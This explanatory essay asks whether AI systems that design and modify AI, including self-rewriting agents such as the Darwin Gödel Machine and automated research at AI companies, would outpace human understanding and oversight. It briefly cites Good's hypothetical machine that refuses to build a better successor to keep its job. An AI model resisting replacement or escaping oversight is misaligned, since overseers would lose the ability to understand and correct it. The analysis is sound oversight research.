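# Whether AI That Designs and Modifies Itself Would Escape Human Understanding and Oversight

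## The claim and the terms it uses

Some people who study artificial intelligence expect AI systems to take over the work of building AI systems, and expect that people will then no longer understand the results well enough to supervise them. In older versions of the argument, the builders were robots or "thinking machines". Today they are large neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The classic statement of the first step is Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

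With the worry about supervision added, the full argument runs:

- (1) AI systems will be able to design and modify AI systems.
- (2a) People will be unable to understand the results.
- (2b) People will lack the incentive to try.
- (3) Oversight requires understanding.
- Therefore such systems will go unsupervised.

Oversight here means that people can notice when a system is going wrong, judge what it is doing, and correct or stop it.

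Premises 2a and 2b are independent. Scholars badly want to read Linear A, a script of Bronze Age Crete, but lack the ability. Almost anyone with a phone could read its terms of service, but almost nobody has enough motive to do it. Under premise 3, oversight requires understanding. Since understanding a system requires both the ability and enough motive to try, lacking either one is enough to rule out oversight.

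An opponent who grants premises 1 and 3 therefore has to refute both 2a and 2b. Better tools for looking inside neural networks would help people understand them, but nobody has to use those tools. A law requiring companies to study their own products would give them a motive, but it wouldn't help with a system that nobody can understand.

The argument also depends on two assumptions that the list leaves out. The first is that people will let AI systems use the abilities described in premise 1, which competition makes likely but not certain. The second is that understanding a system takes separate effort from designing it, since premise 2b matters only if that is true. For most of the history of engineering, a person who designed a bridge or wrote a program had to understand much of it to finish the job. When a machine does the designing, people have to choose to study the result in order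 to understand it.

### How developers train a neural network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its input is numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture or codes that stand for pieces of text. The first layer multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero. The results go to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces the answer, such as "cat" or a probability for every word that might come next in a sentence.

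The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. Training improves them in a loop. The program feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer, and computes a single number, the loss, which is large when the output is badly wrong. For a language model the loss is usually −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the word that did in fact come next. Calculus then yields, for every weight, the rate at which a small change in that weight would change the loss, and the program moves each weight a short way in the direction that lowers it:

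new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

L is the loss and η is a small step size that the developers choose. If a weight is 0.50, its slope is 2 and η is 0.01, the new value is 0.48. The program repeats this for all the weights over a very large number of examples. During this process, nobody decides that 0.48 is the right value or finds out what it is for.

Further rounds of training follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes one common kind, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. Training then makes the sort of text that led to correct answers more likely. Again, the developers choose the procedure but not the weights it produces.

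So the makers of a neural network can know exactly how to build and train it but understand very little about how it works. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. Its makers can inspect every weight, so they have a complete description of the network, and they can run any experiment on it. Yet neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt able to say how it tells a cat from a dog.

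Lillicrap and Kording explained this in terms of compressibility. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, though there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found a comparably short statement of how to judge a position in Go, despite a very long history of instruction books. Engineers who tried to shrink image-recognition networks could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not interpret even the shrunken versions. Lillicrap and Kording attributed the difficulty to the complexity of the world. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns tend to hold them, and much else that can't be derived from a formula. A network that deals with balloons as well as an adult does must store all of that. They thought a trained network might one day be understood through analysis, though possibly only by an intelligence greater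 than ours.

### Three kinds of understanding

Understanding bread can mean several things. Design understanding is the head baker's knowledge of what went into the dough, how the ingredients work together and why the recipe calls for a cold night in the fridge. Mechanistic understanding is the microbiologist's knowledge of how the dough rises, as yeast turns sugar into gas and gluten traps it. Behavioural understanding is the shop assistant's ability to predict, from watching the loaves each morning, that they will double by six o'clock and collapse in a heatwave, even though the assistant knows neither the recipe nor the biology. For thousands of years, bakers had design and behavioural understanding without knowing that microbes existed.

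Developers of neural networks are in roughly the same position as those bakers. They chose the architecture (how the layers connect), the data, the loss and the order of the training stages, and they can give reasons for those choices. Testing gives them a fair amount of behavioural understanding, but they still mostly lack mechanistic understanding. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question AI companies' staff about what they have built. Because mechanistic understanding is so limited, staff would need to understand architecture, design and implementation thoroughly, but would not need to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour any better than the rest of the industry can.

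The argument is valid only if premises 2a, 2b and 3 concern the same kind of understanding, and its plausibility depends heavily on which kind that is. If they concern mechanistic understanding, 2a is already close to true of networks that people designed, so premise 1 adds nothing to the argument. Also, if oversight required mechanistic understanding, nobody would be overseeing the systems now in use. If the premises concern behavioural understanding, 2a looks weak, since testers can question a machine-designed system as they would any other, although no set of tests covers every situation the system will meet. The identity of the designer makes the clearest difference when the premises concern design understanding.

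### What people would lose

People already build and sell networks whose inner workings they cannot explain. If those workings would be unexplained either way, it is not obvious what anyone would lose by letting an AI system decide how the networks are designed and trained.

One well-known argument for alarm about AI does not involve machines designing machines. Grace, Young and Hart (2024) set it out in four steps in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, here a threat to humanity as a whole). First, people have until now developed technology largely by understanding the relevant mechanisms. Second, developers of current AI systems start with random systems and repeatedly modify them towards the behaviour they want, so they do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Third, such systems are more likely to have undesired consequences than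 well-understood ones. Fourth, if the systems are powerful, those consequences may be catastrophic.

Grace and colleagues list two objections. The first is that developing things without understanding them may not be so rare, since drug development appears to involve a lot of trial and error with little understanding of how the drugs work. The second is that the argument, even if each step is right, shows only that the risk is high for a technology, not that the danger to humanity as a whole is more than negligible. The second objection seems correct, because nothing in the four steps gives a probability. The drug comparison is also fair, but it is less reassuring than it looks, because researchers who do not know how a drug works still know which compound they made, and the ability to test it in stages and to withdraw or alter it depends on that knowledge.

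That knowledge is a modest form of design understanding, which people still have for neural networks and would lose if AI did the building. Lillicrap and Kording point out that a set of weights alone is of little use beyond the exact task it already performs, and that a person who wants to change the system later needs the learning rule, the architecture and the loss. If a model flatters its users, for example, its developers may not know which weights are responsible, but they can still check whether the people who rated answers during training preferred the flattering ones, change the ratings, and train again. If another AI system had produced the training recipe and nobody followed the reasoning behind it, the developers would first have to work out what the training was supposed to reward.

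In 1985 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur called this kind of knowledge the "theory" of a program, meaning an understanding held by the people who work on it. Organisations used to assume, reasonably, that whoever wrote a piece of software knew how it worked. *The Substrate Collapse* (2026) argues that this assumption fails when AI writes the code, so the organisation has to find out some other way whether anyone has the theory. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI already writes at least three-quarters of their new code.

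### Self-modification, successor design and automated research

Talk of AI that "builds itself" covers several activities, and each puts design understanding at risk in its own way.

Self-modification means that a running AI system changes its own code, tools or weights. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) adds the condition that the system keeps the changes and uses the revised version from then on. The easiest part to change is the scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls this the harness and regards it as the most concrete case of an agent rewriting itself, because the agent and anyone else with access can edit it. An engineer can compare a rewritten scaffold with the previous version because both are text, but a change to the weights appears only as different numbers,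 which are harder to interpret.

In successor design, an AI system designs or trains a different, later system and can itself remain unchanged. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the extreme case, in which a system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and states that AI has not reached this point. In that case, the reasons behind a design could be lost entirely, because no person would have had to weigh the choices of data, architecture and reward.

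AI R&D automation is the broad term for AI systems doing the engineering and research that produce new AI systems, with any degree of human direction. It includes both successor design and an engineer asking a chatbot to fix one line of a training program. How much design understanding people keep depends on how closely they follow the work.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each AI system builds a more capable successor, which does the same in turn, without people doing the work. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some companies apply the term to any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others reserve it for full autonomy. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the widest sense, which includes cases where humans still do almost everything and does not distinguish between an AI system that improves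 its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. This definition suits Ord's subject, the mathematics of growth, but it is too broad for questions of oversight because it leaves out how much of the work people still follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that growing AI participation in research is not in itself evidence of a sustained loop, in which the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

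The "self" in these phrases can mean more than a single machine rewriting its own code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word only to describe a loop in which AI research leads to better AI, which then speeds up AI research. This loop can include many AI agents, automatic tests, data centres and people, so Chen and colleagues classify methods by what improves and by who validates the improvement. A person may review each change, an automatic check may approve changes while people audit the outcomes, or the loop may run with no human review. This second classification describes the level of human oversight, which can fall anywhere in that range whether a system is changing itself or building something new.

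### The early debate

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave the worry about understanding its first careful statement. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them. He was willing to concede that people could eventually comprehend any machine's behaviour. But machines work much faster than people, so people may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished, when criticism is useless. This version of premise 2a, that understanding may come too late, is weaker than the claim that machines are incomprehensible, and harder to refute.

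Wiener's main example was IBM's work on checkers. The simplest game-playing program scores each possible move with fixed weights for pieces won, mobility and so on. A learning program also reviews past games, works out which weighting would have best matched the games it won, and plays on with the new weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs were clearly better at checkers than the people who had programmed them. He concluded that the technique leaves the designer and operator without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

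Wiener supported something like premise 3 by arguing that control depends on feedback. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have good muscles and still be unable to stand, because no signals from his limbs tell him what position he is in. Operators with a working off switch can similarly lack the information they need to use it: "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." An early idea similar to premise 2b appears in *Machines Smarter than Men?*, a U.S. News & World Report interview in which Wiener called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness". He was speaking of people too dazzled by the word "machine" to find out what machines can and cannot do.

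Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in the journal *Science* in September 1960. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine has no will of its own and that, barring the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down. He thought that to believe otherwise was to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion. If Samuel was right, whoever writes the instructions has the design understanding and can change the instructions when the machine misbehaves.

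Samuel never changed this position. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the new field neither a myth nor a threat to man, and said that one of its two main approaches aimed to fully understand the intellectual processes involved. In comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified and complained about people who blamed the computer for human failings. He conceded that recent advances in computer chips would have made Wiener even more anxious.

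Good (1962) observed in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that programs could now play draughts and prove theorems, which weakened the old claim that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do. One program had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its mirror image, a neater proof than its programmers were likely to have thought of. In a note, Good suggested that people tend to credit a machine with a "judgement" when its designers do not fully understand the logic of its decision. He expected such judgements to arise through reinforcement, which strengthens whatever has worked.

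That is a fair description of what machine learning went on to do, and it left Samuel's sentence literally true but much less reassuring. A computer that trains a network does exactly what the training program specifies. But the program specifies how to adjust the weights, and what the adjusted weights will do depends on the data. What people have "put in" now includes patterns in more text than any programmer could read. The finished behaviour does follow from the programmers' rules, as Samuel insisted, but through so many tiny adjustments that nobody can retrace them. His own checkers program was a small example of this, since he had given it a method for revising its weights and it beat him using the weights that method produced.

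Samuel's reply still holds for the recipe, which people can choose, explain and change. Good expected them to lose that too. His 1965 paper describes a first ultraintelligent machine built around vast artificial neural circuitry, taught by reward and correction much as a child is, and behaving in ways that theory could partly explain. Ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would devise. He also considered a machine that refused to design a better one for fear of losing its job, and said it could keep adding equipment to itself until it had changed beyond recognition. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which would leave people relying on the machine's own account of how to control it.

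## How far AI systems now design and modify AI systems

Premise 1, that AI systems will be able to design and modify AI systems, is already true in a weak sense, since a chatbot can help an engineer fix a training program. The rest of the argument depends on a stronger version, in which AI systems make the design choices themselves for so much of the system that no person has to work them out.

An AI could change several parts of an AI system. The shallowest is the scaffold, followed by the training code, which runs the loop of examples and corrections, and then the data that supply the examples. The learning algorithm, which sets how the weights change, and the architecture are deeper, and the weights are deepest. Even above the weights, the deeper a change is, the less an engineer can tell from its text how the finished system will behave.

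### An agent that rewrites its own scaffold

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built an agent that edits its own scaffold. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Zhang and colleagues considered such proofs impossible in practice, so they tested each change instead. They started with one simple coding agent, which consisted of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Then they ran this loop 80 times:

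1. The program picks a parent from an archive of working agents. It favours agents that score well and agents with few offspring, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to a further 140.
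5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the program discards it.

(The task counts are those for SWE-bench, a test in which an agent must fix real bugs in existing software.)

Keeping the weaker variants mattered because two changes on the way to the best agent, at the 4th and 56th rounds, produced versions that scored lower than their parents. The program could still build on these versions, and a later descendant outscored every agent before it.

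On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first one. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score more than doubled, from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from ordinary engineering changes. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, while a descendant could view chosen lines and replace a single piece of text. Other descendants made several attempts at a task and had a second model choose the best one.

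Zhang and colleagues also tested two cut-down versions to find out what caused the improvement. In one, the original agent made all the changes but was not itself improved by them. The agents it produced got better at first, but the gains soon tapered off. The other version kept no archive, so each change built on the latest version, and one bad change made later improvements harder. The full version beat both, which is good evidence that the agent's changes to itself made it better at making further changes.

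The agent improved, but the size of the gain is less certain. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, its score rose 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full Polyglot test, which includes tasks outside that sample, the gain was 16.5 points, almost a third smaller. The improvement also carried over to other settings. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%.

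The agent could not change its underlying model, whose weights stayed frozen throughout. It also could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, or the tests used to measure improvement. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training programs, but they left that for later because training a large model takes so much computing. Even without such training, a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

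Other projects have removed one of these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two more systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by how promising all its descendants are, and Live-SWE-Agent builds itself new tools while working on a task.

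Zhang and colleagues warned that repeated self-modification could produce increasingly complex logic that people cannot interpret, but in their own experiment people could still understand much of the design. The archive recorded every change and its ancestry. An engineer could see, for example, that one version added the ability to view files line by line, and could read in the logs why the agent had proposed it.

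### Training code, data and learning algorithms

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting program was, and Anthropic does not claim that real training would speed up as much. But all the models and the human started from the same program, so their results can be compared fairly.

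This is superhuman skill at improving training code, but it is narrow, because people had fixed the goal and the measure of success in advance. A faster program that passes the same checks also does not change the purpose of the training, so people still understand that part of the design.

*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Stanford, addresses three ways in which models still depend on people. First, models learn poorly from a small collection of documents, so Yang used a language model to expand the collection into a larger and more varied body of text, then trained on that. Second, models need human writing to train on. Given a fixed amount of it, a model improved its basic abilities by producing extra training text for itself, without help from a more polished model. Third, models rely on people to develop their learning algorithms. Yang had AI systems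 propose ideas for training and an automated system carry them out, which allowed a search through more configurations than researchers could explore by hand. Yang described the work as a small step.

In this work, models supply the training text or procedure rather than setting their own weights one by one. The usual training process then adjusts the weights through repeated small corrections. People can inspect the text and the procedure. However, someone who reads a thousand machine-written documents can say what they are about and still have little idea what a network will learn from ten million of them. The same is true of documents that people wrote, but with machine-made data, a person may never have decided what the documents were supposed to teach.

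### Chips and robots

AI systems also help design the hardware they run on. The Chinese business journalist 吕 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* that Google has built a circuit proposed by Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve into the next generation of its TPUs, chips used to train and run AI models.

Robots that build robots, which featured in older versions of the argument, exist in a modest form. In 2015 Fumiya Iida, a roboticist at the University of Cambridge, and colleagues described a robot arm that assembled small robots from motorized plastic cubes. A camera measured how far each one travelled. The arm then built a new generation, keeping the best designs and mutating or combining others. After ten generations of ten robots each, the fastest robot moved more than twice as fast as the fastest in the first generation.

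Iida's loop resembles the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine in that it varies designs, tests them, keeps the better ones and repeats. It is successor design without self-modification, because the arm stayed the same. The robots it built were simple enough that a person could take one apart and see how it walked. The arm also depended on people for cubes, motors and glue, and it had to build and time every robot in the real world. A program can copy and test itself much faster, which is a large part of why the worry has moved from robots to software.

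### How much of the work AI now does

Beyond these experiments, the companies that build the largest models have published figures on what they let AI do in practice. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic adds that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that eight times is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

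Claude can write 80% of the code without doing 80% of the design. An engineer who has worked out how a program should be organised can have Claude type nearly all of it and still understand it well. A better measure would record who decides how to do the work, and Anthropic published something close to one in September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Its headline finding was that Claude leads about a quarter of that research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

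"Leads" is level 4 on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research group. The scale runs from level 0, where AI takes no part, through assistance to collaboration at level 3. At level 4, a person gives a high-level goal, Claude does most of the work from start to finish, and people supervise, check and make the final decision. At level 5, AI works with full autonomy. In Anthropic's example of level 4, a system that processes data overnight has broken down, and an engineer gives Claude the failure report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, deals with whatever else comes up, reruns the system, compares the results and writes an explanation.

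Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. By August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company arrived at these numbers. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July and sorted them into a hierarchy ending in 378 specific task types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned the grade.

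The line between collaborating and leading is partly a matter of judgement, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a modest change in the grader's standard could raise or lower the 26% considerably. Such a change could hardly explain the whole rise from under 1% in six months. The broken data system is a useful case for design understanding because the engineer may learn from Claude's written explanation exactly what failed and why the repair works, or may just see that the results match and move on to the next job.

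OpenAI instead measures the share of tasks that its agents finish without help. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined where agents still perform unevenly.

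The unevenness is large. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) sets out, OpenAI put the success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and at 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. Length matters too:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
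| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both rates at least doubled in seven months, but they are still low for work that has to run unattended. If a project consists of five tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, and any failure ruins the whole, the project succeeds about 2% of the time. Agents can check their work and try again, so real projects should do better, but for now a person usually has to step in somewhere. OpenAI still pays a good deal for the help. Its heaviest users run up as much as $23,000 a day in agent costs, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026).

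The practice has spread to China. 吕 reports that Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said an agent running on the company's GLM-5.3 model did most of the work of getting a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, to run on Chinese-made chips within two weeks. Tang thought full recursive self-improvement was still far off, but that a loop had begun in which models improve the systems that run them.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI

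A company could hand most of its coding to AI without making faster progress. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, investigated whether this had happened at Anthropic. Its researchers worked with the company's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

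METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received: data on several stages of training, the computing used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, but it did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

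Much of the published case rests on an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. The calculation compares two slopes:

acceleration = (rise in score per month since October 2025) ÷ (rise in score per month from March 2024 to October 2025)

METR concludes overall that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate that includes the newest internal models is about 1.9 times. According to Mowshowitz, a person who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos Preview. That argument is hard to sustain when the unreleased models are included.

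Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the benchmarks put the number anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. The 1.4 figure might mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals, or that some of its jump has causes specific to the company, which would make the jump a poor guide to the field. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

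METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speedup to AI assistance, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. If the contributions add up, AI assistance accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and would alone have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. At the bottom of METR's interval, the same calculation gives about 1.24 times the old rate.

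Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the researchers found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say which ones depended on redacted material, but it acknowledged that much of that material had more than one plausible interpretation. However, Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so they are unlikely to have read one into the data.

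Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. The weak point in the argument is the assumption that the acceleration compounds. One estimate of how much the pace has changed, with an interval from 1.3 to 3, shows that AI assistance has helped, but it provides little evidence about whether each gain will make the next one larger.

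### What people still contribute

Some limits on the pace lie outside the AI systems. Every experiment needs computing time, and some need weeks of it. Anthropic already has more ideas and projects than it can pursue, and human review of code has become a bottleneck there. The general rule is Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest stays as slow as before, then

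overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If half the job is done 8 times faster (*p* = 1/2, *s* = 8), the whole job goes only about 1.8 times faster. Even if that half took no time, the whole job would go only twice as fast. OpenAI similarly expects the overall pace of its research to lag behind its figures for code and experiments.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, so readers largely cannot check this finding. In any case, Amdahl's law is a stronger objection to forecasts of an explosion than to premise 1. If chips limit progress to twice its old pace, AI systems may still be making most of the design choices, although the slower pace would give people more time to study the results.

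In an essay on the limits of recursive self-improvement, Salvaggio asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. AI development in 2026 is not a single mind making itself smarter by its own efforts. The Darwin Gödel Machine never changed its underlying model. Anthropic improves as a company, with engineers, chips, a budget and many thousands of agents, and Claude is one part of it. An older Claude model that helps train a newer one does not itself improve.

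But the argument about oversight doesn't depend on a system designing itself. People can lose design understanding whether the designer was the system itself, an earlier model, or many agents working with a few engineers. Salvaggio's question is an objection to loose claims that machines create themselves, but it doesn't refute premise 1.

A more direct objection to the premise is that people still choose the goals. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. 吕 considers deciding what to do the weakest part of OpenAI's automation. Anthropic likewise finds large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. It considers research taste (a sense of which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach) a human advantage for now.

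Anthropic tried to measure a small part of that judgement. Its staff reviewed real sessions in which a researcher and Claude had worked on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. It rated Mythos Preview's step as better 64% of the time. For Opus 4.5, the best model five months earlier, the figure was 51%.

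The 64% figure is weak evidence about who has better judgement in general, because the staff had picked moments when the person went wrong. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the person's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If a fraction *f* of a researcher's decisions are of the weak kind and the rest are strong, the model does better in roughly 0.64*f* + 0.20(1 − *f*) of all cases. That exceeds one half only when *f* is above about 68%, and a working researcher is unlikely to go wrong that often. This estimate ignores middling decisions, but it suggests that people were still better overall at choosing the next step in spring 2026. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that their lead was shrinking.

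Anthropic has two replies to the claim that the work still left to humans is the work that matters. The first is that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well, while ideas as big as a new architecture arrive years apart. The second is that taste may be another ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The first reply is stronger because it describes work that already happens. The second is a guess from past cases, and Anthropic itself says it is unclear whether present methods can produce such judgement.

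Which decisions people keep matters for oversight. Anthropic's engineers now supply the goal and no longer need to supply the method. In one of the company's safety research projects, people chose the problem and the scoring rule, and the agents designed every experiment. Someone who chose the goal knows what a system is for, but not necessarily why its training data has a particular mix or which alternatives the agents tried and dropped.

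## Whether people can keep up with the volume of AI-made work

Premise 2a, that people will be unable to understand the results, could come true even if no single result is hard to understand, because there may be too many of them. Bodkin and colleagues think this volume could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot follow.

Engineers at Anthropic can probably follow the code that Claude writes there, if they have time to read it. Anthropic counts code as good only if it works and another engineer can understand it and build on it. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026, though not all staff agreed.

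Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines of code a day and its members read all of each other's work. AI then raises output eightfold, the increase Anthropic reported per engineer. If the team spends the same amount of time reading, at the same speed, people read at most 1,000 of the 8,000 new lines each day. Over a working year of 250 days, at least 1.75 million lines that no one has read enter the system.

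The team could use the time it saves on writing to read more. If it used to write for six hours a day and read for two, and now reads for all eight, it can read 4,000 lines a day. That is still only half of what the AI writes, and it leaves nobody any time to decide what to build.

Many faults also come from two pieces of code that work separately but conflict with each other. If the team reads one line in eight, chosen at random, the chance that it has read both of two conflicting lines is 1/8 × 1/8, or one in 64. Reviewers look first at the changes that seem risky, so they should catch more faults than they would by choosing at random, but they need to know the system fairly well to tell which changes are risky.

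Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, call the shortfall the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

This definition of oversight includes understanding the process as well as controlling it, so a team that approves changes it hasn't understood achieves little oversight. In the illustration, the need for oversight grows eightfold while the amount achieved stays the same. The need could grow further if AI makes more errors than people do, or if faster progress makes each research decision more consequential. A company may also achieve less oversight than its staff could manage, because checking costs money or because nobody bothers to do it.

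Automation could narrow the gap too. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to check results, though they might spend it making models more capable instead, as Chan and colleagues note. AI agents leave detailed logs of their work, and a company can monitor the agents continuously, which human employees would not accept. Better AI systems may also make fewer mistakes. Chan and colleagues proposed ways to measure these effects but did not estimate which are larger.

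### Code review in open-source projects

The largest body of evidence so far comes from code review. Programmers usually submit new code as a pull request, a set of changes that someone else can read and comment on before it is merged into the project. Bodkin and colleagues collected pull requests from the public AI projects of 224 organisations on GitHub, where much of the world's software is developed. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents came into use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests.

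Bodkin and colleagues looked for three kinds of trace to detect AI-written code. Some tools add a note such as "Generated with Claude Code" to the record of a change. Some agents submit pull requests from their own accounts. Others store their work under names that start with a standard prefix, such as "codex/". The researchers found no such traces in early 2024, but found them in 17% of pull requests in the second quarter of 2026. The true share is higher, since many tools leave no trace and some projects erase the record when they merge a change.

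The median regular contributor submitted about 6,300 lines in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026, or 2.8 times as many. Bodkin and colleagues treated 42 accounts separately because each had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, usually a sign of automated submission. The table shows the share of merged pull requests that a person other than the author reviewed, and the number of human comments per thousand lines in the reviewed pull requests.

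| Pull requests | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments, early 2024 | Comments, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI detected | none found | 71% | none found | 1.4 |
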